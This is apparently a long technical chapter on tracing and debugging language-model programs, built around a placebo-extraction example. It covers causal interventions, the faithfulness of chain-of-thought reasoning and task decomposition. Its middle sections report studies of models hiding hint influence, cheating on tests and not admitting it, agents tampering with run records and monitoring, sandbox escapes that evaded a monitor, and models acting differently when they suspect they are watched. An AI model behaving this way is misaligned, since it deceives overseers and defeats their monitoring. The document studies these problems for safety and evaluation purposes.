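Now suppose the placebo program has another fault. The code that builds the answer prompt drops the last of the three paragraphs. A score of 0.72 puts paragraph 31 in third place, so the answer call still doesn't receive it. The developer tests every combination of repairs. The counts in this example are also invented.

| Repair | Correct answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
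| None | 3 |
| Raise paragraph 31's score | 3 |
| Fix the prompt code | 3 |
| Both | 15 |

If two faults are each enough to make a run fail, a developer who tests one repair at a time would conclude that neither matters. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the term "overdetermination" for outcomes with several causes that are each sufficient. The "but-for" test used in law, which checks whether the harm would have happened without a particular act, misses these causes. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that something can be a cause without passing this test.

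*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started. The fire doesn't depend on the lightning as things stand, but it would if the arsonist had not dropped the match. The equivalent test for the placebo program is to make each repair with the other already in place. Raising the score then increases the number of correct answers from 3 to 15, and so does fixing the code. The Shapley value of each repair is 0.30, the average of 0 and 0.60.

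The developer first has to suspect that there are two faults, and testing every pair of the run's 44 model calls and code steps would mean 946 combinations. A better guide is the trace of the failed repair, which shows that the sorting code chose paragraph 31 but the answer call received only two paragraphs. Before deciding that a repair had no effect, a developer should check that the change reached the step it was supposed to help.

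### Unrealistic replacements

An intervention can succeed because the replacement gives the program too much help. If the developer adds the sentence "The placebo was a sugar pill" to the answer prompt, the program will probably succeed every time, but this shows only that the model can copy an answer. Changing paragraph 31's score to 0.72 is a fairer test because the model still has to work from the paper's text, although it doesn't show that any scoring prompt would give the paragraph such a score.

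A replacement can also contradict the rest of the run. Suppose a coding agent breaks a file, and the developer deletes the mistake from the agent's history but leaves the file broken. This situation is very unlikely to arise naturally, so the developer may learn little about the original failure from how the agent behaves in it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest starting before the mistake or changing the history and the file together. The next section covers a similar problem for researchers who edit a model's chain of thought.

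Restoring paragraph 31 pushes paragraph 22 out of the prompt, so the improvement might come from removing paragraph 22. To check, the developer can replace paragraph 22 with an irrelevant paragraph of similar length. If the success rate stays near 0.15, the content of paragraph 31 probably made the difference.

### Tools with irreversible effects

The placebo program only reads a paper, so re-running it does no harm. An agent that sends emails or payments may send them again in every re-run. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500, crashes, and restarts from a point before the transfer. The bank would recognise an exact repeat by its reference number, but the restarted agent generates a new number, so the bank pays again. In a simulation, all ten runs with a restart led to a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restart did.

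Returning the recorded response instead of calling the bank prevents a second payment, but it can create a different problem. If a recorded response shows that the agent created a calendar entry, the replay doesn't create one, and a later live step that looks for the entry will fail for a reason unrelated to the original error. Luan and colleagues therefore require that live steps not depend on such changes unless the developer restores them first. Chawla and Koul recommend running destructive tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered a way to undo changes.

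### The cost of repeated runs

With replay, each re-run in the placebo test needs about two live calls, one for the answer and one for the verifier. The 40 runs therefore need about 80 calls, whereas running the whole program 40 times would take about 1,680. But halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs.

Searching a long run for the responsible step costs far more. If an agent takes 200 steps and the developer redraws each one 20 times, continuing to the end each time, the search needs

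20 × (200 × 201)/2 = 402,000

live steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated how the chance of success changed over the course of 47 failed runs by coding agents. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and the point of no return a median of six steps later. Yet in only 13 of the runs did the estimates on both sides of the decisive step rest on at least 32 continuations.

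Reading the trace first and testing only the likeliest steps usually takes less compute. With five suspect steps, 20 edited runs and 20 controls for each would come to 200 partial runs. Each run has to continue long enough for the effect of a repair to appear. TraceElephant may have gained only a little from re-execution partly because its method checked only three steps after each change.

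## When reported reasoning does not match the computation

Re-running steps takes many model calls, so a developer may prefer to read the model's own account. Many current models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Suppose the developer of the placebo program switches the scoring calls to such a model, and call 31 again returns 0.12. The model writes that the paragraph lists what the control patients swallowed but never uses the word "placebo", so the paragraph probably doesn't answer the question.

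This seems to explain the low score, which the prompt and the number alone could not. The developer might add a line to the scoring prompt saying that a placebo can go by other names, but that will help only if the missing word actually lowered the score.

### Five ways to judge a passage of reasoning

Faithfulness is the degree to which reported reasoning reflects the factors that produced the output. It is easily confused with four other qualities.

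| Quality | Question about call 31's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Did the missing word actually lower the score? |
| Plausibility | Would a reader find the account convincing? |
| Correctness | Are its statements true, and does its conclusion follow? |
| Completeness | Does it include every factor that mattered? |
| Usefulness for monitoring | Could a reader tell from it that the call was going wrong? |

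If the model gave the paragraph a low score because the word "placebo" was missing, its stated reasoning is faithful but incorrect, since a sugar pill is a placebo even if the paper doesn't call it one. If the model gave the low score because the paragraph was unusually short, the reasoning is plausible but unfaithful. If both factors affected the score, the reasoning is incomplete.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is not faithful. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test to save time, when it actually deletes the test because training rewarded it for passing tests. The stated motive is false, but anyone reading the reasoning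 would still catch the deletion.

### Why stored reasoning isn't enough

The case against relying on stored reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trace stores what the model said.
2. An explanation of an output needs the factors that produced it.
3. What the model said can omit or misstate those factors.
4. So stored reasoning alone doesn't establish the explanation.

The first premise arguably understates the role of the chain of thought. A language model generates each token from the text before it, so the reasoning is an input to the answer as well as an account of it. But the answer may not depend on the reasoning just because it was available, in the same way that call 42 may not have depended on paragraph 22, which was in its prompt.

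The second premise may ask for too much, since a developer fixing a prompt doesn't need to know how every activation contributed. Other methods of explanation also have problems. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that tools that read a small model's activations gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. But even a modest explanation has to include something that affected the output, and a convincing passage of reasoning might not include anything that did.

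A sceptic can challenge the third premise by arguing that models misreport their reasoning mainly in artificial tests and rarely in ordinary use. This is an empirical question, and failure rates in the experiments below range from 0.04% to over 98%, depending on the model and on what the researchers counted.

Even if all three premises are true, it can still be sensible to believe a model's reported reasoning, just as people often believe witnesses who are sometimes wrong. If tests showed that the reasoning was faithful 99 times out of 100, believing it would be sensible, but partly because of the tests, which would need to cover the same model and a similar task. The conclusion is right but narrow, since it allows stored reasoning to be good evidence.

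### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness uses a hint whose influence researchers can measure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should say so. The faithfulness rate is

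(switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test to show that hints could change models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which might make the reasoning more likely to mention what influenced the answer.

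*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues (not the TraceElephant team), tested two such models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful passages tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The Anthropic study also examined reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. When this training made models exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

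Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It also varied with the type of hint, from 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation to 79.4% for a stolen answer key.

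DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 75% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgment. Because the rate depends on the test as well as the model, a developer can't simply look up a model's rate.

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. For the professor hint, one of Young's methods searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. It counted the hint as acknowledged in 97.3% of cases. A Claude model, asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 53.9%. A model might mention the hint without admitting to following it, for example by writing that a professor favours C, saying it will work the problem out independently, and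 then finding an argument for C.

Chance may also lower some of the rates. Models can change their answers between identical requests, and Young ran each question only once without a hint. Each kind of hint had 5,976 runs, and the "earlier conversation" hint produced 650 switches. If 2% of answers moved to the hinted option by chance, about 120 of those 650 switches would be random, and the test would wrongly count nearly all of them as unfaithful. The same number of random switches would affect the professor hint's rate much less, because that hint produced 2,034 switches.

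Storing the reasoning still helps. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the reasoning and the visible answer for words related to the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. An auditor who saw only the answers would miss more than half of the acknowledged hints. The 55.4% may be too high, because the search terms included common words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which a long passage could easily contain for other reasons.

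### Editing the reasoning

Other tests leave the question alone and change the reasoning. In an early example, Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The main edits were:

- **Truncation.** Researchers cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. If it is already the final answer, the missing sentences probably made no difference.
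- **Corruption.** They insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not be relying on what it wrote.
- **Paraphrase.** They reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. Here a changed answer is the warning sign, because it suggests that the wording affected the answer in a way a reader wouldn't notice.

How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely across tasks, partly because some questions are easy enough for the model to answer without written steps. Reasoning that repeats what the model could have worked out anyway will fail the truncation test, even if the model used it.

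Corruption has a further problem, similar to the unrealistic replacements in the previous section. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, replaced the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and re-ran the rest. The faithfulness score was

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

where a is the original answer, a* is the new one, and S is how similar a second model judged them to be, from 0 to 1. The answer stayed nearly the same in 96% of science questions and 92% of general knowledge questions, but in only 20% of maths questions.

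Khanzadeh concludes that the agent's stated reasoning on factual questions mostly didn't determine its answers. But the agent often noticed the planted error in a later step and corrected it, as a careful person would. In one run, the researcher forced it to start from the premise that humans don't cause global warming, and it still ended with nearly its original answer. If the later steps show the correction, the new answer may follow from the new reasoning, and the test can't distinguish this from a case where the agent ignored its reasoning.

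The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the sample size. The paper describes an audit of 30 traces, but a rate of 96% on science requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% on general knowledge requires at least 12 more, which makes 35. The difference between maths and factual questions is large enough to be interesting, but the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

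Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions, which rarely include hints such as a professor's preference for option C. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro salt flat, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. In each pair, one answer should be yes and the other no.

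Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In the paper's example, it reasoned correctly that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina. It also answered no to the opposite question in 126 of 200 attempts. There it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, an objection it hadn't raised to the first question.

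A model can also contradict itself by accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues set strict criteria. They counted a pair only if the model did at least 50 percentage points worse on one version, leaned towards yes or no across that whole group of questions, and made errors in the same direction. The share of pairs counted was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

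Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore has a failure rate of 0.04% in Arcuschin and colleagues' test and 75% in Anthropic's hint test. These figures are compatible because the hint test counts only cases in which an improper hint changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair, including the great majority in which the model had no strong bias to conceal. Together, the results suggest that serious failures of this kind are rare on simple factual questions, but that when something does sway a model, its reasoning often won't reveal it.

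The failed pairs may also arise because different wording makes a model recall different facts, from which it then reasons faithfully. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in a median of 18% of failed pairs, the model cited the same facts both times but changed its argument, which inconsistent recall can't explain. In about half of the failed pairs, only the facts differed. The researchers suspect that in these cases the model selected facts to fit its answer, and tests of its activations gave some support for this, but inconsistent recall remains a possible explanation.

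They also found bad reasoning behind correct answers. One competition problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single example with n = 2. When that example failed, the model wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints, and it concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is correct, but the model had done no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model labeled the step invalid.

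Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for casting doubt on an answer than for confirming it. This is good advice for evaluators, because a visible mistake in call 31's reasoning is a reason to distrust its score, but finding no mistake is a much weaker reason to trust it.

### Agents that use tools

Agents can also repeat false information from their tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from one of three tools. The models repeated plausible false content in 68.0% of cases when it came from a web search, 40.1% when it came from a second model that summarised documents, and 35.5% when it came from a tool that runs code. Only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content from search or code included a warning to the user.

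When two Qwen models gave a wrong number from a code tool as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and included the correct number in 64% to 73%. A developer could find such an error in seconds by reading the reasoning, but would see no sign of it in the answer.

The models' reasoning still doesn't fully explain why they trusted the tool over their own result. When Yang and colleagues presented the same wrong outputs as information from the user, the rate at which six models adopted them fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. Something about receiving the number from a tool made a large difference, although the two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call.

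*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents before they took consequential actions. The agents sometimes acted even when the researchers had withheld the decisive evidence. An agent that can act without the evidence might also ignore it when it is available. The paper describes its measure as "observable support rather than internal reliance", so the results show whether the evidence justified an action but not whether the agent used it.

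Asking an agent about its conduct afterwards is even less reliable than reading its chain of thought. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. An answer given later can't have influenced the action, whereas a chain of thought might have, so a trace should store them separately.

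### When a cited paragraph makes no difference

Suppose the placebo program processes another paper and passes paragraphs 5, 12 and 30 to the answer call. It answers "lactose tablets" and cites paragraph 12. The developer removes paragraph 12, repeats the call 20 times, and gets "lactose tablets" every time. (This example and its numbers are invented.)

The test shows that the model rarely, if ever, needs paragraph 12 to reach this answer when the other two are present. The answer didn't change in any of the 20 runs, so the true rate of change is probably below 14%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. The citation could still be accurate, because paragraph 30 might also mention lactose, so that either paragraph is enough. Or the model might be guessing lactose because it is a common placebo, and adding a citation that fits.

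Two more tests can separate these explanations. The table gives the number of "lactose tablets" answers in 20 runs under each.

| Change to the prompt | Paragraph 30 repeats the fact | The model is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Remove 12 and 30 | 1 | 19 |
| Remove 30 and change "lactose" to "cornflour" in 12 | 0 | 18 |

If the results look like the middle column, the model can take the answer from paragraph 12, and the citation is reasonable but incomplete. If they look like the last column, the model added the citation afterwards to justify its answer, and the developer should worry about papers that used some other placebo.

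Even the middle column doesn't show which paragraph the model used in the original call, and no experiment that only adds and removes text can show this. Both paragraphs were in the prompt, and the model may have relied on paragraph 30 alone. These results also don't show that the answer is wrong. The trial may well have used lactose tablets, which the developer can check by reading paragraph 12.

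The trace should keep the declared citation even though it failed the first test. It should also store each test's result next to the citation, with the number of runs and the exact change to the prompt.

### Full text, summaries and encrypted reasoning

Developers often can't read the full chain of thought because providers may summarize, encrypt or omit it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared several providers' documentation. As of May 2026, Anthropic could return reasoning in full, as a summary written by a model, or not at all, and its Fable and Mythos models omitted it by default. OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens. Some providers also return encrypted reasoning, which the developer can't read but can send back with the next request so the model can continue from where it stopped.

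A model's reasoning may leave out a factor that affected the answer, and a summary of that reasoning may leave out more. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in just 4.1% of the runs in which it adopted a wrong number from the code tool. The researchers had full reasoning from the Qwen models but only summaries from the GPT models. GPT-5.4 mini may rarely have detected the conflict, or it may have detected it and the summaries left that out.

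A trace should therefore label the form of the reasoning as well as storing it.

| What the provider returned | Label | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Declared, full | Evidence of what the model wrote |
| Summary | Declared, summarised by a model | Evidence of the main points, but an omission means little |
| Encrypted text | Declared, unreadable | Keep it, because a replay may need it |
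| Token count only | Provider's count, text withheld | Evidence of how much the model wrote |
| No reasoning | Switched off, not produced or not recorded | Record which of the three applies |

The run's capture settings should include the form of reasoning the developer requested, so that nobody mistakes withheld reasoning for no reasoning. An evaluator checking a reasoning summary for signs of misconduct can report any it finds, but if it finds none, "could not judge" is usually a more accurate verdict than "pass".

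### Reasoning the task requires

Supporters of chain-of-thought monitoring have a good reply to the hint experiments. Choosing option C because a professor recommended it needs no intermediate steps, so the model can follow the hint without mentioning it. But a standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete without writing. If a difficult task requires a plan with more steps than that, the model must write some of them down, where a person or another model can read them.

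In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods. They accept that monitoring will miss some misconduct, and warn that the opportunity to monitor may be fragile.

Some of the evidence above fits this reply. In Khanzadeh's small study, changing the reasoning altered far more answers in maths than in science, where the model could rely on remembered facts. In a recent incident that also fits, OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but they described this openly in their reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings.

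The reply seems right about long plans, which safety researchers worry about most, but it is much less helpful to the developer of the placebo program. A modern model can score one paragraph without writing anything first, so call 31's reasoning could be wrong about the missing word and the score would be the same. Many steps in language model programs are like this. Splitting a task into small calls makes more of the intermediate results visible, as the next section discusses, but it also means each call needs less written reasoning.

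### How monitorability is changing

The reply also depends on how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and that amount is growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. AISI had warned of this in May, but the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some of these properties were weakening faster than expected.

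One of AISI's tests used maths problems that the model had to solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

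In another test, AISI told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the released product may behave differently. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

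Models may also behave differently if they suspect someone is watching. In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. Results from faithfulness tests before release may therefore not hold afterwards.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and others studied two abilities that could make a model's reasoning less informative: solving problems without a chain of thought, and controlling what the chain of thought contains. Models improved at solving problems without a chain of thought as they got better at predicting text during pretraining, and with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over the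 chain of thought. Wang and others expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

They also call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and other work supports this caution. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on several tests of each kind and found that how closely control over reasoning tracked monitorability depended on which tests were paired. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated low control as reassuring. Nine months later that reassurance is weaker, though a model's ability to control its reasoning doesn't show that it does so in normal use.

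AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but found no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Developers may be able to slow it through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning C carries information about its output Y. The quantity is called mutual information:

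I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty after reading it. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative.

This is encouraging for monitoring, but it may be less useful for explanation. If the first line of the reasoning included the score of 0.12, it would remove all uncertainty about call 31's output, but the developer still would not know whether the missing word affected the score.

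## What can be inferred from a program's structure

Some facts about a run don't depend on anything the model wrote about itself. In the placebo run, the trace shows that call 42 received only paragraphs 9, 14 and 22 and had no tools. The model therefore can't have read about the sugar pill in paragraph 31 during that call, and this would be true even if it had written that it checked the whole paper.

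### What a missing paragraph shows

The argument has three premises:

1. The trace includes everything that reached call 42.
2. A model call can draw only on its input and on what the model learned in training.
3. Paragraph 31 isn't in the input.

So call 42's input did not include paragraph 31. The premise most likely to be false is that the trace recorded the whole input. The tracer may have cut the text, or the provider may have added a memory of earlier conversations or web search results. Comparing token counts is a partial check. If the recorded text is 94 tokens long and the provider also reports 94, the input did not contain another paragraph, unless the provider leaves its own additions out of the count.

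The conclusion applies only to a paragraph's text, because the fact in it may also appear in another paragraph. If paragraph 22 had also mentioned a sugar pill, that paragraph could have supplied the fact to call 42, so the developer also has to read the three paragraphs.

This evidence can reveal when a correct answer has no basis in the paper. Suppose call 42 had answered "sugar pill". An evaluator with the correct answer would mark it correct, but the trace would show that the model had either remembered the trial or guessed. The developer would still need to fix the program, because it would probably fail on a new trial with an unusual placebo.

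### What a received paragraph doesn't show

The presence of a paragraph in the prompt does not show that the model used it. If paragraph 31 had been in the prompt and the model had answered "sugar pill", the answer could have come from the paragraph, from training data about the trial, or from a guess based on common placebos.

A citation doesn't establish that a model took a claim from the cited passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered passages so that they no longer contained the value a model had given, then looked for answers that still gave it. In the four larger models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims from memory still cited a passage, although the passage stated something else. Such claims made up 8% to 20% of the claims that the study traced either to memory or to the passages.

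Models can also ignore definitions in their prompts. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write a calculation as a graph of operations and then state an answer. For one set of school maths problems, they redefined the arithmetic signs in the prompt, so that "+" might mean a + b − 2. When ordinary code executed Qwen3-4B's graphs under the new definitions, 44.29% of the results were right. Only 0.20% of the model's stated answers were right, and 42.0% matched the answers to the original problems. The researchers think the model had memorised those answers, but it could also have done ordinary arithmetic out of habit, which would give the same numbers.

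The record alone can show that a call never received paragraph 31. If the call did receive it, the developer has to change the paragraph and repeat the call to find out whether the call used it.

### Limiting what each call receives

A paragraph's absence from a step's input is informative only if the program withholds some of its material from that step. If an agent resends its whole conversation with every call, each step has received nearly everything, so the trace rules out very little. In the placebo program, by contrast, each scoring call receives a single paragraph, so the score of 0.12 can't reflect anything in the other 39.

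Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller calls, each with only the input it needs. Some tools enforce these limits. In *LACUNA* (2026), a system for calling agents from ordinary programs, a developer can limit what an agent sees by putting the call in its own function. The agent then receives the text passed to that function but none of the caller's local variables. It can still use definitions available to the whole file, so if one of them opens documents, the agent could read paragraphs it was not passed.

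Claude Code's sub-agents have their own context windows, according to *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025). But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tasks in the agents it examined. A developer reading traces from agents without such isolation will seldom be able to say that a step lacked a particular piece of information.

### Answering subquestions separately

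In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether limiting inputs makes reasoning more faithful. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In "factored decomposition", the model splits a question into subquestions, answers each in a fresh context, and then answers the original question from the results. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model answers in one call that The Shins formed in 1996 and in another that Paramore formed in 2004. Neither call receives the original question.

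The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with writing subquestions and answers in a single context.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

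In the test with planted mistakes, most of the increase came from the subquestion format, and separate contexts added little. Less favorably, the increase could also mean that decomposition lets more mistakes through to the final answer.

The result for suggested answers is better evidence for limiting inputs. The subquestion format alone made the model more suggestible. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts made it much less suggestible, because those calls no longer received the user's suggestion. The remaining loss of 9.2 points probably occurred because the suggestion could still influence how the model wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer. A different bias, introduced by making option A correct in every example in the prompt, had little effect on any of the three methods. The study covered one model and four sets of questions, and it had no direct record of the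 model's actual reasoning for comparison.

### Hiding the question

A year earlier, Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, had built a system with stricter limits. It starts with a question and a numbered list of statements, then repeats two steps:

1. A selection model receives the question and the list, and returns only the numbers of the statements it considers relevant. Ordinary code looks up their text.
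2. An inference model receives those statements without the question and writes a conclusion, which joins the list.

After each round, another model judges whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. On science questions, the call that picks the answer receives only that conclusion and the options. If the system runs out of rounds, it answers "Unknown".

With 7-billion-parameter models, the system solved 88.1% of logic puzzles correctly, compared with 65.4% for a model that wrote a proof and an answer in one go. It scored 83.2% on science questions, or 72.9% when the list included irrelevant statements. It made up facts in at most 1% of the science problems, compared with up to 60% for the proof-and-answer model. Its selection model can return only numbers, so it has hardly any way to invent a fact.

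Creswell and Shanahan also removed the facts from the logic puzzles and left only the rules. This lowered the accuracy of their system, run without its search for the best line of reasoning, by 48.8 percentage points, mainly because it answered "Unknown". The proof-and-answer model lost 4.3 points, so it can't have relied much on the facts. When they replaced the statements for the science questions with unrelated ones, the system still got 9.4% right and the proof-and-answer model 30.0%. The 30.0% is weak evidence that the model answered from memory, because guessing among four options would give 25%.

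The design guarantees where the inference model's statements come from, but not that its conclusions follow from them.

### Tests on newer models

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested the effect of withholding text on six recent models. They used 499 pictures of strange scenes, each with a question and a false statement of what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when one call received both the picture and the statement. In a two-call version, the first call described the picture and the second answered from the description and the statement. GPT-5.1 then scored 63.7% if the first call also received the statement and 84.2% if it didn't.

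Withholding the statement from the first call raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points and four other models' scores by between 3.5 and 8.2 points, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by 5.2 points. Whether or not this improved the answers, the statement can't have swayed the first call in any of the six models, because that call never received it. But expectations from training could still sway it. GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3% when it received the picture with no statement.

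*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models use their own intermediate results. Each model first filled in a structure, such as a checklist, then gave a result that should follow from it by a fixed rule. The researchers then edited this structure, left the original material in the prompt, and asked for the result again. On fact-checking questions, the models' results matched their checklists in about 72% of cases, but matched the checklist both before and after an edit in only about 49%.

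The largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74% to 16% on a task that involved predicting what short programs return. It could probably work out the result from the code without needing the edited steps. A model might also be right to ignore an edit that contradicts the rest of its prompt. However, the models generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, which careful checking wouldn't explain.

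The gap nearly disappeared when models had to pass the checklist to ordinary code, which then computed the result. Such code was not trained and has no other input, so its output can come only from what it receives. The same is true of the sorting code in the placebo program, so the forty scores and the code completely explain why it selected paragraphs 9, 14 and 22.

### Three case studies from Ought

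In Reppert and colleagues' method, the developer reads the traces of failures in ICE and improves the faulty step. They applied it to three tasks. Each program began with just two steps, finding the best paragraph and answering from it. The researchers then rewrote the failing steps or split them further.

| Task | Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a trial's placebo | 20 trials | 25% | 65% |
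| Describe how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 trial groups | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 questions | 38% | 69% |

In the second task, the original program made 64 errors. In 51 of them, it reported that the paper didn't mention how well participants kept to the treatment, although the paper did. In all 51, the chosen paragraph didn't contain the information, so a better answer prompt could not have helped.

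The researchers therefore changed how the program chose paragraphs. The program now measured how likely the model was to write that the answer was "not mentioned" in each paragraph, and kept the paragraphs with the lowest likelihood. The share of relevant paragraphs that the program found rose from 9% to 76%, and accuracy rose to 61%. Adding worked examples to the answer prompt raised accuracy to 70%. The same two changes produced the improvement on language-processing papers.

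Although these gains show that reading traces helps developers find faults, they don't show that the program's design faithfully explains its answers. On a related task, deciding whether a trial used a placebo at all, accuracy on 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%. The improved program had two branches, one that examined the groups in the trial and one that asked about each paragraph separately. The design and the score alone don't show whether both branches mattered.

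The traces showed that nearly all the improvement came from the paragraphs. Whenever the other branch found a likely placebo group, it also judged that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and returned "unclear". A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, getting only two fewer trials right, so very different methods can have almost the same accuracy.

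A fixed rule combined the answers from the two branches, so the researchers could see which branch had determined the result, but not why the model had said yes to a particular paragraph.

### Which objections defeat the inference?

Smaller steps can lose context. Reppert and colleagues found paragraphs that mentioned a trial's groups without specifying the trial, so they had a model add the missing context in square brackets. Adding this step to the program raised accuracy from 55% to 65% at identifying experiments, but lowered it from 78% to 75% at identifying groups and from 61% to 54% on the treatment question. Factored decomposition was also 4.2 points less accurate than a chain of thought.

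This is a good reason to avoid splitting some tasks, but the inference still holds, because even a call that performs badly hasn't read text it wasn't given. The repair can cause trouble, though, because a bracketed note in paragraph 9 might mention the sugar pill. The developer therefore has to check the text a call received, not just the paragraph numbers.

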